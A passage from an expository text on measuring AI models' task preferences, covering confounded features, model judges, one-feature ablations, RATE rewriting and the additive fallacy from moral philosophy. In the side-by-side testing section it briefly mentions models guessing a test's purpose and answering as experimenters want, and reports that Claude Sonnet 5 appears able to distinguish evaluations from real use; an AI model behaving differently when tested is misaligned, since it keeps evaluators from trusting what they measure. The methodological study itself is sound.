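Blumer and colleagues avoided most rating errors by choosing features that a program can calculate. They tested five models on 200 numbers between 0 and 999, 200 common American baby names and 199 fictional cities. In each domain, they offered each model 200 pairs in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. Models tended to choose larger numbers (70% to 79% of the time), names popular among babies born in 2020 (65% to 75%), and names with more soft sounds (53% to 62%).

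Testing 183 combinations of model and feature at a 5% threshold would produce about nine false positives if no feature mattered, so the researchers used a stricter threshold. They also counted each pair once, although it represented up to 100 comparisons.

They measured each feature in two ways. The raw win rate is how often an option wins when the feature favours it. The other measure comes from a logistic regression, a version of regression suited to win-or-lose outcomes, in which each feature multiplies an option's odds of winning by $e^{\beta}$. An option with the feature should therefore beat an otherwise equivalent option without it with probability

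$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

The two measures can disagree because the raw win rate includes the effects of correlated features. For example, larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so a preference for size alone would give numbers with larger digit sums a raw win rate above 50%. A regression can remove this effect, but it can also attribute too much of a shared effect to one feature. Names popular in 2020 and names popular in 2000 both have high win rates, but many names were popular in both years, so the regression may attribute most of their shared effect to one year.

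A feature's raw win rate can differ greatly from its win rate in controlled comparisons. Multiples of 10, for example, had raw win rates of 37% to 52% across the five models, which suggests indifference or dislike. But when Blumer and colleagues built pairs of numbers that differed in this feature and as little else as possible, the multiples of 10 won 81% to 85% of the time.

A likely reason is that the features overlap by definition. Every multiple of 10 is also even and a multiple of 5, and most models chose those numbers less than half the time. Suppose that being even and being a multiple of 5 each lower the log-odds of being chosen by 0.5, and being a multiple of 10 adds 0.8. Against a number with none of these features, a multiple of 10 has net log-odds of −0.2 and is chosen 45% of the time. The coefficient of 0.8 on its own corresponds to 69%, but that is the rate against an even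 multiple of 5 that is not a multiple of 10, and no such number exists.

Across the features as a whole, the regression's predictions correlated with the win rates in the specially built pairs at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. This is evidence that an evaluator can learn something about causes from a first pass, at least for short options with exactly measured features. A task description of several sentences has many more features, and a program can't calculate how difficult the task is.

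A feature can also end up on the shortlist because of how the question was worded. When asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. An evaluator who used only that wording would have concluded that the model strongly prefers names early in the alphabet.

### Features missing from the list

Regression holds constant only the features in the equation. If the evaluator omits a feature that affects the choice, any listed feature that correlates with it takes over part of its effect. For a single omission, the error in the listed feature's coefficient is

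$$\text{effect of the omitted feature} \times \text{its slope on the listed feature},$$

where the slope is how much the omitted feature changes with each unit of the listed one, after allowing for the other predictors. There is no error if either quantity is zero. Collecting more tasks of the same kind changes neither.

For example, name length and theme may be confounded in the fictional cities. The models tended to reject longer city names, which won less than 43% of the time. But the themes that Gemini 2.5 Flash disliked contain long names such as "Wainwright's Wheel" and "Bishop's Crossing", while the themes it liked include shorter ones such as Rome, Troy and Asgard. An evaluator who measured only one of these features could mistake a dislike of medieval trades for a dislike of long names, or just as easily the reverse. Comparing long and short names within a theme would help separate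 the two.

Blumer and colleagues used simulation to try to rule out a hidden cause. They ranked the items at random 25,000 times, used each ranking to decide every comparison, and recorded each feature's win rate. An unrelated preference can easily look like a preference for a listed feature. In one random ranking, for example, palindromes won only 32% of the time, partly because few of the pairs compared a palindrome with another kind of number.

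The simulation is a good check against coincidence, and the preference for larger numbers is far too strong to be coincidental. However, the simulation can't rule out the influence of omitted features. Those features mislead when they are systematically connected with a listed feature, and a random ranking has no such connection. The specially built pairs don't solve the problem either, because the researchers could match them only on features they had identified.

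To look for missing features, an evaluator can read the options whose scores the regression predicts worst. If ten tasks score far above their predictions and all ten involve a deadline, urgency belongs on the list. The evaluator can also fit the regression on part of the set and predict the rest. Poor predictions suggest that a feature is missing, but the list can be incomplete even when predictions are good, because a listed feature can stand in for an omitted one as long as the two occur together.

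### When a model rates the features

Using a model as judge makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks, but the judge may share biases with the model under test, because both may have learned from similar data and may come from the same developer. If the judge gives higher helpfulness ratings to tasks it would prefer, those ratings will predict the choices of any model with similar preferences, whether or not helpfulness influences those choices.

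Suppose the judge's helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.40 with its own preferences, and its preferences correlate at 0.80 with those of the tested model. If the ratings and the tested model's preferences have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.32. An evaluator could easily report this as a moderate preference for helpful tasks. Adding the judge's other ratings to the regression may not help, because the same bias can affect them all.

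The danger is greatest for features that involve a value judgement, because "helpful" and "substantive" leave far more room for the judge's tastes than "asks for code" or "contains a deadline". An evaluator can replace a broad rating with several factual questions, such as how many people benefit and how much time the answer saves them. People can also rate a random sample of the tasks as a check. A second judge from another developer costs less than human ratings, but the two judges may agree because they share a bias.

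The evaluator can also test for the problem directly by having the judge choose between the same tasks. If the judge's choices account for most of the link between its ratings and the tested model's preferences, shared taste is a serious possibility. That result wouldn't prove shared taste, because both models might prefer helpful tasks for the same reason.

Using a model to help choose the features or write the options raises a similar concern. In the study by Blumer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested some of the features and wrote the city names, and it was also one of the models tested. The list could therefore be missing a feature that affects Gemini's choices but that Gemini would never suggest, though this doesn't invalidate the measured win rates.

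### How Anthropic changed its method

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped relying on correlations to measure the effect of each feature. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, keeps the tournament of 3,600 tasks but adds families of tasks written to differ in one dimension, such as difficulty or harm. Each version of a task competes against the same set of reference tasks. The card reports the effect as a *preference slope*, the average change in win rate for each extra unit of the dimension. Unlike a correlation, a slope doesn't grow just because the set includes more harmful or more difficult tasks.

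Mythos 5 had the most positive slopes of any model tested for difficulty, benefit and generativity (how far a task calls for invention rather than retrieval). Its difficulty slope was only slightly higher than Mythos Preview's. This supports the earlier finding that Mythos Preview favours difficult tasks, as long as rewriting the tasks didn't also make them more novel or complex.

The new results also showed that, for every model, the win rate rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, a pattern that a single correlation can't show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks later, describes the same pattern in that model for difficulty, generativity and agency. Slopes can hide this pattern too. If a model chooses easy, moderate and very hard versions of a task 30%, 60% and 30% of the time, the average slope is zero even though difficulty affects its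 choices. Anthropic therefore published the full curves alongside the slopes.

Sonnet 5 had the most positive slopes for benefit and for stakes, and Anthropic had not seen such a strong preference for high-stakes tasks in other models. High-stakes dilemmas were among the top tasks for earlier models in the tournament, but those tasks were also difficult and useful, so Anthropic could estimate the effect of stakes separately only with the task families.

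## Changing one feature at a time

Anthropic's task families extend the one-feature test, which in its basic form needs only two versions of a task. Most of the work goes into writing the versions, because almost any edit to a text changes several features at once.

### The procedure

Suppose a regression suggests that a model favours urgent tasks. The experimenter first has to decide what "urgent" means. It could mean a close deadline, an anxious user, or serious consequences if the work is late, and each needs its own test.

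To test whether a system's preferences track how close a deadline is, a researcher might compare "Please proofread our tenants' newsletter, which goes out in an hour" with the same request ending "in a month". Both versions give a deadline and are about the same length. Leaving the deadline out of one version would be a worse test, because the versions would also differ in length and in how much the user has explained.

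Next, judges who don't know the hypothesis read the versions in random order. Judges who know it are likely to look for the intended difference and miss others. The judges rate each version on the target feature and on any other feature that might matter, such as difficulty, stakes or the user's mood. The target ratings should differ clearly and the others should hardly differ. The ratings only cover the listed features, so it also helps to ask the judges what else is different. A judge might point out that a user with an hour to go probably wants a quick skim, which makes the task easier. The experimenter can then rewrite both versions to ask for a full proofread.

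The system then chooses between the options, presented in both orders, over enough trials to detect a difference of the expected size. Finally, the experimenter repeats the test with different material, such as a tax return, a software bug and a wedding speech.

The number of base tasks often matters more than the number of trials. Let $m$ be the number of base tasks, $n$ the number of trials for each version of each task, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the feature's true effect from one task to another. When win rates are near 0.5, the standard error of the average effect is

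$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{0.5}{mn}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.15, then 800 trials spread over 20 tasks give a standard error of about 0.05. The same 800 trials on two tasks give 0.11, and extra trials on those two tasks can't bring it below 0.106. With only one task, the experimenter can't estimate $\tau$ or know whether the result would hold for another task.

### Why Mythos Preview liked inventing languages

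Designing new languages was among Claude Mythos Preview's top choices in the tournament of 3,600 tasks, a preference that Anthropic considered "somewhat unusual". The preference might track the subject of language or something else about those tasks. To find out, Anthropic ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace part of something to see whether an effect remains.

One ablation changed the subject, and Mythos Preview's preference for constructing new musical, mathematical or ecological systems was as strong as its preference for constructing new languages. Another kept the subject but reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list, which made it significantly less appealing. Anthropic concluded that the preference tracks complexity and novelty rather than the subject.

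Changing the subject rules out the idea that these tasks appeal only because they involve language. It doesn't show that subject is irrelevant, because the model might also like music, mathematics and ecology for their own sake. Inventing a new system of parking permits would be a tougher test. "As much as" is also a claim of no difference, so it needs a margin of error. With 100 trials per version and win rates near 0.5, the 95% margin is about ±14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate preference for languages. It could also miss one if all the versions won nearly every trial.

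The vocabulary list shows that an invented language isn't enough to make a task appealing. But the shorter task is simpler, less novel and quicker to finish, and it leaves the model fewer decisions. Any of these could explain the drop. Three more tasks would help to separate them:

| Task | If only complexity matters | If only novelty matters | If only freedom to invent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
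| Write a full reference grammar of Finnish | Appealing | Unappealing | Unappealing |
| Invent one word for a feeling that English has no word for | Unappealing | Appealing | Appealing |
| Work out the grammar of an unfamiliar invented language from 20 sentences | Appealing | Appealing | Unappealing |

Anthropic describes the ablations in a few sentences and doesn't report the number of tasks or trials, the win rates, or the wording of the versions. A reader can't tell whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test, or whether the result comes from one vocabulary list or many. The conclusion is plausible and fits the later task families, in which Mythos Preview's win rate kept rising with generativity, but it is best treated as a promising first result.

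Anthropic says the model's explanations agree with the ablations. Mythos Preview described being drawn to multidisciplinary and philosophical tasks, and often dismissed practical ones as redundant. In one example, it chose to develop an immersive art experience about an animal's senses rather than a low-cost water filter, although it considered the filter more useful. The two tasks differ in so many ways that the choice is weak evidence about any one feature.

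Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, preferred tasks more the more generative they were, across the whole scale, but did not share the earlier models' preference for constructed languages. If constructed-language tasks were attractive only because they are generative, Mythos 5.1 should have liked them too. This is indirect evidence that something else attracted the earlier models, because it compares different models, and urgent requests may have pushed the language tasks out of the top 20. But it is a good reason to repeat the change of subject on each new model.

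### Side by side or against a third option

An experimenter can ask the system to choose between the two versions, or pair each version with the same third option and compare how often the system chooses each version.

Comparing the two versions directly takes far fewer trials than comparing each with a third option. Suppose their scores differ by 0.3 in a Thurstonian model with variances of 1. The higher-scoring version should win 58% of direct comparisons, and a 58% win rate is significant at the usual 95% level after about 140 trials. If the third option has the same score as the weaker version, the two versions will beat it about 50% and 58% of the time. Because both win rates contain sampling error, the difference between them is significant only after about 270 trials per version, or 540 in total.

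Side-by-side tests have the drawback of revealing what the experimenter is testing. If two newsletter requests differ only in their deadlines, the system has only the deadline to choose by. It may choose based on a feature it would ignore when choosing among ordinary tasks, or give the answer it thinks the experimenter wants. The second risk is greatest for features such as harm, where one choice is obviously the proper one. Some models may well notice the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, although this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

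Comparing each version with a third, reference option hides the comparison between them, because the system never sees both versions together. However, the reference option's score has to be close to theirs. If it is 3 points below the weaker version's, the two versions will win 98.3% and 99.0% of their trials, and the difference between them will almost disappear. It is safer to use several reference options with a range of scores, and the same ones for both versions.

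Anthropic's task families follow this design, and one feature they vary is the warmth of the request. In the tests for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that every model preferred slightly warm requests to both insulting and overly flattering ones. Comparing only the two extremes could have missed this, which is one reason to write several versions (seven, for example) that range from one extreme to the other. Anthropic calculated its margins of error by *bootstrapping* over families, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of families, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. The margins therefore reflect differences between tasks as well as chance variation in the choices.

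With the same design, Anthropic did not find in Sonnet 5 the aversion to insulting requests that it had seen in earlier models, and concluded that Sonnet 5 is not averse to tasks presented in a cold, contemptuous manner. Anthropic doesn't state how many families or trials it used, so it is hard to know how small an aversion the test could have detected.

Two effects could also be cancelling out. A contemptuous request may suggest that the user is under pressure and the stakes are high, and Sonnet 5 has an unusually strong preference for high-stakes tasks. Asking blind judges to rate the stakes of the insulting versions would show whether this explanation is worth pursuing.

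### Longer text and implied information

Length is the easiest unintended change to spot, but it can be hard to avoid. An experimenter can control for it by adding a third version that is longer but otherwise the same as the original. For example, if the harder version of a coding task adds two requirements, the third version could add two sentences of harmless background instead. If the AI chooses the third version as often as the original, length probably doesn't explain the effect of the harder version. The background has to be relevant enough to keep the request from rambling, since that would be another change.

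Implied information is harder to spot because it isn't in the text. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to find out how much models valued changes to their own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations. It asked them to choose between these changes and being more helpful to users. In 71% of the responses in which Mythos 5.1 chose the change, it reasoned that the change would be good for users. When Anthropic removed all responses containing this reasoning, the rate at which Mythos 5.1 chose the changes fell from 25% to 13%.

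So perhaps half of the apparent preference came from a benefit to users that the experimenters hadn't meant to offer. The share is uncertain because the model may have mentioned users to justify a choice it would have made anyway. Filtering also leaves a different mix of trials, since some changes are much easier to defend as good for users than others. A more direct test would be to add a sentence saying that users would notice no difference, and see whether the model still chose the change.

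### When a language model writes the versions

An experimenter who needs hundreds of pairs will probably ask a language model to write them. Asking for a "more helpful" text tests a different feature from asking for a text with more relevant information. Even with clear instructions, the model may also change features it wasn't asked to change.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to make a film review start with a vowel, and it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When they told it to undo the change, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". GPT-4o also corrected typos in reviews without being asked.

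Reber and colleagues studied how much a feature of a response affects its score from a *reward model*, a model that scores a language model's responses and is widely used in training. Comparing the scores of the original and a rewrite is the obvious method, but it can mislead because the rewrite may change other features too. In one example, a review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. The two-point increase is more likely due to the fixed typos than to the new first letter.

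Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the review started with a vowel again, but it had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is therefore zero. For a text $y$ that has the feature, the general formula is

$$S(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - S(\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

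where $S$ is the score, $\text{Re}(y,0)$ rewrites $y$ to remove the feature, and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ rewrites it to add the feature. For a text without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The experimenter then averages the differences over many texts. It is worth averaging the two groups separately too, because Reber and colleagues found that adding a feature and removing it can have effects of quite different sizes.

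In a test of RATE, typos were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the right answer was close to zero. As the share of misspelt words increased, both the single-rewrite method and a simple comparison of the two groups' average scores made starting with a vowel look more harmful. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

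For several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger estimates than RATE of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. RATE is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. This is reasonable for typos, which GPT-4o nearly always corrects. It is much less reasonable for difficulty, because a rewriter will tend to add detail when making a task harder and cut detail when making it easier, so the two rewrites will still differ in length. RATE only cancels changes that happen in both directions, so it can't remove a confound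 like length that varies with the target feature.

The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the target feature is present. If the outcome is a win rate, this will often be false. Suppose fixing typos adds 0.5 to a task's score. In a Thurstonian model with variances of 1, this would raise a win rate of 50% to 64%, but a win rate of 98% to only about 99%. An experimenter who adapts RATE to choices should therefore compare fitted scores rather than win rates. The assumption could still fail, for example if typos matter more in an insulting request than in a polite one.

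The second rewrite also provides a check. The original and the second rewrite should have the same level of the target feature, so a system that prefers one of them must be responding to something else. Reber and colleagues found such a problem when they rewrote chatbot responses twice for sentiment and the scores did not return to their original distribution. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a rewriter that adds 40 words and then removes 40 will pass even though length was a confound in the comparison.

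Researchers still need to read the texts. Reber and colleagues concede that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective. They found that reading the rewrites worked well for confirming that the target feature had changed, but less well for catching unwanted changes.

### A checklist for judging a one-feature test

- Do the researchers define the feature precisely enough for someone else to write new versions?
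- Do they publish the versions? If so, read several pairs and look for differences in length, detail, tone and what a reader would infer about the user.
- Did blind judges rate features other than the target, and did anyone ask them what else had changed?
- How many base tasks did the researchers use, and do the margins of error allow for differences between tasks? A thousand trials on one pair are still a test of one pair.
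- If the two versions appeared side by side, could the system have guessed the purpose of the test?
- If the researchers used a third option, were the win rates far enough from 0% and 100% for a difference to show?
- If they report no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?
- If a language model wrote the versions, did the researchers compare rewrites with rewrites? Would the rewriter make the same unwanted changes in both directions?
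- Does the conclusion name a single feature when the versions differed in several, as a vocabulary list and a whole language do?
- Does the conclusion cover kinds of task that the researchers never tried?

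## When a one-feature test does not generalise

A one-feature test can be free of confounds and still mislead someone who applies its result to other tasks. Suppose an experimenter writes an easy and a hard version of a request to translate a letter, neither with a deadline. A system picks the easy version over an alternative task in 30% of trials, and the hard version over the same alternative in 60%. Blind judges notice no difference between the versions except difficulty.

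This is good evidence that difficulty matters here. But a clean test varies difficulty while holding everything else at a single setting, so it doesn't show that the same change in difficulty would raise the win rate of any task by about 30 points. Similarly, if both versions had won 45% of their trials, that wouldn't have shown that difficulty never matters.

Now suppose the experimenter repeats the test with a deadline an hour away and gets these (invented) win rates against the same alternative:

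| | Easy | Hard | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (no deadline) | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Urgent | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Each row is a valid one-feature test, but anyone who ran only the top row would predict the wrong direction for urgent tasks. If the effect changes gradually as the deadline gets closer, it must be zero at some deadline in between. An experimenter who chose that deadline would find no effect of difficulty, even though difficulty matters at shorter and longer deadlines.

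Before claiming a reversal, the experimenter needs evidence that each of the two effects differs from zero. A significant difference between them isn't enough, since effects of +0.30 and +0.05 can also differ significantly, though both are positive. This reversal would be clear with 200 trials for each of the four versions, but with 20, the drop in urgent tasks could easily be chance.

### The additive fallacy

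Moral philosophers also use one-feature tests, with intuitions in place of win rates. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes James Rachels's test of whether killing is worse than letting someone die. In one case, a man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. In the other, another man arrives with the same plan, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by. Neither man seems to have acted worse than the other. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

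Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls reasoning of this kind a contrast argument. It has four steps:

1. Describe two cases that differ only in the factor of interest.
2. Judge whether one case is morally worse than the other.
3. Attribute any difference to the factor, since nothing else varies. If there is no difference, conclude that the factor carries no weight in this pair.
4. Extend the verdict to all other cases.

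The last step is fallacious because it relies on the assumption that a factor that makes a difference in one case does so in every case. If that were true, one pair of cases in which killing is no worse would prove that it is never worse.

The assumption seems natural to anyone who thinks that factors combine by addition. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $w_i$ be its weight. On the additive view, the value of a case is

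$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

When value is a weighted sum of the factors, adding the first factor and holding the others fixed changes the value by $w_1$, because the other terms cancel. Any two cases that differ only in the first factor therefore give the same weight, whatever the other factors are. If value is instead $x_1 \times x_2$, adding the first factor changes it by $x_2$, which is zero when the second factor is absent.

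Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, counts the additive model's support for contrast cases among its attractions. This is the right direction of inference, because someone with independent grounds for additivity may generalise from one pair of cases, but the pair itself is no evidence that factors add. The practical consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, is that a consideration's strength in one set of circumstances can't be inferred from its strength in another.

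Another weakness of Rachels's cases is that both men want to murder a relative, which may be so appalling that people miss a smaller difference between them. Similarly, if an AI almost never chooses either version of a task, the test may miss the effect of the feature that differs between them.

### Organic unities and holism about reasons

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming additivity. He held that there are *organic unities*, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown gives everyday examples: mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. Similarly, a language model might readily take on comic writing and letters of condolence but avoid a comic letter of condolence.

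For Jonathan Dancy, the change is in the part rather than the whole. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue, and no longer any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe it is red. Reasons for action can reverse too. That an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest against an intrusive law.

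Moore and Dancy are concerned with what is good or reasonable, not with what anyone chooses, but the same arithmetic applies to choices. Let $D$ be 1 for hard tasks and $U$ be 1 for urgent ones. This equation reproduces the four win rates in the table:

$$P = 0.30 + 0.30D + 0.40U - 0.50DU.$$

In Moore's terms, difficulty and urgency each keep their appeal when combined, but the combination carries a penalty of 0.50. In Dancy's terms, the contribution of difficulty is $0.30 - 0.50U$, so it is positive in non-urgent tasks and negative in urgent ones. Both interpretations describe the same equation, so win rates cannot distinguish between them, and an experimenter who only needs to predict choices does not have to settle the dispute.

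Holism allows some features to have the same effect in every case. Dancy denies only that reasons have to be invariant. He also thinks we can learn from comparing cases, though one case can only suggest how a feature works in another. Holism also allows weighing, and *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) argues that a model based on scales can handle weights that depend on context. But an experimenter would need to measure such weights again in each new context.

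### Redescribing the features

A defender of additivity can reply that these examples use the wrong features. Keeling illustrates this with a bomb that has one switch in London and another in Chicago, and goes off only if exactly one is flipped. Two villains are each trying to reach a different switch. We should panic if only one gets through, but not if both do.

No additive weights can represent this, because if either villain's success alone justifies panic, adding the two together can only strengthen the case for it. But as Keeling points out, an additivist can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not the villains' movements. Alternatively, the additivist can call the movements derivative reasons and apply the additive model only to the more basic reasons behind them. Keeling thinks neither reply is obviously ad hoc. An additivist can also give both replies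 to his other example, John Horty's case of a runner who is put off by heat and by rain, but less so by the two together because rain makes the heat more bearable.

Graham Oddie applies this strategy to a view inspired by Kant. On this view, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, so its effect reverses. Brown illustrates the ranking with these values:

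| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Oddie replaces happiness with "just deserts", which a person receives if they are either happy and virtuous or unhappy and vicious. The values then add up exactly, with virtue contributing 4 and just deserts 2.

The win rates for the translation tasks respond to the same treatment. Difficulty and urgency each place a demand on the system, so an easy idle task makes no demands, a hard urgent one makes two, and the others make one each. Sorting the tasks by whether they make exactly one demand gives:

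| | No demands or two | Exactly one demand | Effect of exactly one demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Urgent | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The reversal disappears. Perhaps the system prefers a moderate challenge, whatever its source. This would fit Anthropic's finding that win rates rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall.

However, redescription is too easy to count as evidence. Whenever the four win rates in a 2×2 table are all different, regrouping them so that the highest and lowest are in opposite corners removes every reversal. So the new feature has to predict something beyond the four win rates it was based on. For example, the experimenter could add a strict house style as a third source of demand. If the system likes a moderate challenge, this should make the easy idle letter more attractive and the easy urgent one less so. If the system only dislikes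 doing hard work in a hurry, the house style gives it no reason to avoid the easy urgent letter.

This treatment doesn't work for some patterns. Suppose a system picks a task 80% of the time if it is both harmless and clearly specified, and 20% of the time otherwise. In a two-by-two table of these features, their effects add up only if the win rates in opposite corners have equal sums on some scale. Here one pair of opposite corners contains 80% and 20%, and the other contains 20% twice. Rearranging the table doesn't change this, and any change of scale keeps the three 20% values equal to each other and different from the 80%. Oddie proves the corresponding result for moral views that value only the combination of virtue and happiness. The experimenter can still describe the pattern with a single feature, "harmless and clearly specified", but can't split it into two independent contributions.

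### When additivity is a substantive claim

In a different reply to Kagan, Brown argues that many supposed counterexamples to additivity rely on a careless definition, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This definition is absurd because it counts overlapping parts twice. "X and X" is the same as X, so X would have to be worth twice as much as itself, which is possible only if everything has a value of zero.

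Brown's own definition adds up only parts that don't overlap. His parts are propositions, and the smallest ones rule out a single possibility each. For the translation tasks, they are:

| Smallest part | Value |
|---|---|
| The task is not easy and idle | 0.40 |
| The task is not hard and idle | 0.10 |
| The task is not easy and urgent | 0 |
| The task is not hard and urgent | 0.20 |

The last three are true of an easy idle task, so its value is 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30, matching the original table. The other three win rates also match. Brown proves that this is possible whatever the values of the complete options. Additivity of this kind is therefore compatible with Kant's reversal, the translation tasks, and any other set of results. It can fit any four win rates because it has four adjustable values, and it gives no predictions about other tasks.

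Even on Brown's definition, the difference between a hard task and an easy one can depend on urgency, so contrast arguments that generalise from one pair are still mistaken. Brown suggests renaming this mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

According to Brown, additivity is a substantive claim when the parts can exist on their own. You could cut a painting in two and hang each half separately, so it makes sense to ask whether the whole is worth the sum of the halves. Often it isn't, because the contrast between the halves may be what makes the painting good. An experimenter can test additivity for a job that consists of a translation and a summary by offering each alone and then both together. But nobody can offer a system difficulty on its own, because difficulty always belongs to some task that also has a length and a degree of urgency.

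Additivity can still be a testable claim about features if the experimenter fixes the list of features in advance. A model with one contribution from difficulty and one from urgency has only three adjustable numbers, including the baseline, to fit four win rates. Brown considers such restrictions arbitrary as part of the definition of additivity, but they are useful to an experimenter because they make the model falsifiable.

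### Preferential independence and additive scores

Preferential independence, on which the fixed values of the other features don't affect the ranking, is a weaker claim than additivity and is often enough. *Notes on separability* (2023) gives the condition for three features:

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3)\succeq(x'_1,x'_2,x_3) \iff (x_1,x_2,x'_3)\succeq(x'_1,x'_2,x'_3),$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The third feature is the same on both sides of each comparison, so changing it from $x_3$ to $x'_3$ should make no difference to the ranking.

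To test preferential independence, the experimenter repeats the comparison with the other features fixed at different values and checks whether the preference changes direction. The translation tasks fail this test because the hard version ranks above the easy one when both are idle and below it when both are urgent. If a preference passes, a direction or true tie found at one set of values holds at the others, though the size of the effect may vary.

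Additive scores need more than this. They give each feature its own contribution, so that

$$U(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

ranks the options correctly. Gérard Debreu, an economist, proved in 1960 that preferential independence is enough if at least three features matter, they vary continuously, and the condition holds for every group of features. To test this, the experimenter has to vary features in groups as well as singly. For instance, a system that prefers a hard short task to an easy long one when the request is polite should do the same when it is rude.

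With only two features, preferential independence is not enough. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey used a further condition, now called double cancellation, which takes at least three levels of each feature to test. These invented win rates violate it:

| | No deadline | Due this week | Due today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

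The win rates rise along every row and down every column, so neither feature's effect reverses. An easy task due this week does better than a moderate one with no deadline (0.35 against 0.30), so in an additive score, moving from no deadline to this week must add more than moving from easy to moderate. A moderate task due today does better than a hard one due this week (0.75 against 0.65), so moving from this week to today must add more than moving from moderate to hard. Together, these two inequalities imply that an easy task due today should do better than a hard one with no deadline. It does worse (0.40 against 0.60), so no additive score can rank these nine tasks correctly.

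Passing this test on nine tasks would not prove that an additive score exists for every level of difficulty and urgency. A practical alternative is to fit additive scores to part of the data and see how well they predict the rest.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on decisions with several objectives covers the case in which scores must also predict choices between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which task the system does. One gamble gives a hard urgent task on heads and an easy idle one on tails. The other gives a hard idle task on heads and an easy urgent one on tails. Both gambles give a 50% chance of a hard task and a 50% chance of an urgent one, so a system whose utilities add across features should be indifferent between them. The system in the 2×2 table should prefer the second gamble, because both of its outcomes have higher win rates than either outcome of the first. This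 test only works if the system handles probabilities sensibly, which has to be checked separately.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one feature differs with the level of another. Some interactions are a product of the scale. Suppose making a task harder raises its win rate from 0.50 to 0.73 in one background and from 0.88 to 0.95 in another. The increases are 0.23 and 0.07, so difficulty seems to matter about three times as much in the first background. But convert the win rates to log-odds,

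$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

and they go from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, to within rounding. On this scale the two effects are equal, and the interaction disappears.

*Notes on separability* explains that any increasing transformation of a score preserves the ranking but generally not additivity. An interaction is *removable* if some increasing transformation eliminates it. Such a transformation always exists for a 2×2 table in which neither feature reverses or loses its effect, so anyone who claims that the effect is bigger in one row than in the other has to say on which scale.

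An increasing transformation $f$ cannot remove a reversal, because it keeps $f(0.60)$ above $f(0.30)$ and $f(0.50)$ below $f(0.70)$. Difficulty therefore still helps idle tasks and hurts urgent ones, and no single contribution from difficulty can do both. The nine-task table shows that an interaction can be irremovable even without a reversal.

Log-odds are a better choice than an arbitrary scale because the Elo and Bradley–Terry models use them, and scores in those models also have to predict choices against other alternatives. Suppose the experimenter replaces the alternative with one that scores 2 higher in log-odds. If the model is right, the win rates become 0.12 and 0.27 in the first background, and 0.50 and 0.73 in the second. The increases are now 0.15 and 0.23, so difficulty seems to matter more in the second background, although the system's preferences haven't changed. In log-odds,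 both effects are still 1. Rerunning part of the study with a second alternative is therefore a good way to check the choice of scale.

The problem is worse when the system gives the same answer every time, as a language model nearly does at temperature 0. Suppose that difficulty and urgency each add 1 to a task's score, which starts at 0:

| Score of the alternative | Tasks the system picks over it | Where difficulty changes the choice |
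|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All except easy idle | Idle tasks only |
| 1.5 | Hard urgent only | Urgent tasks only |

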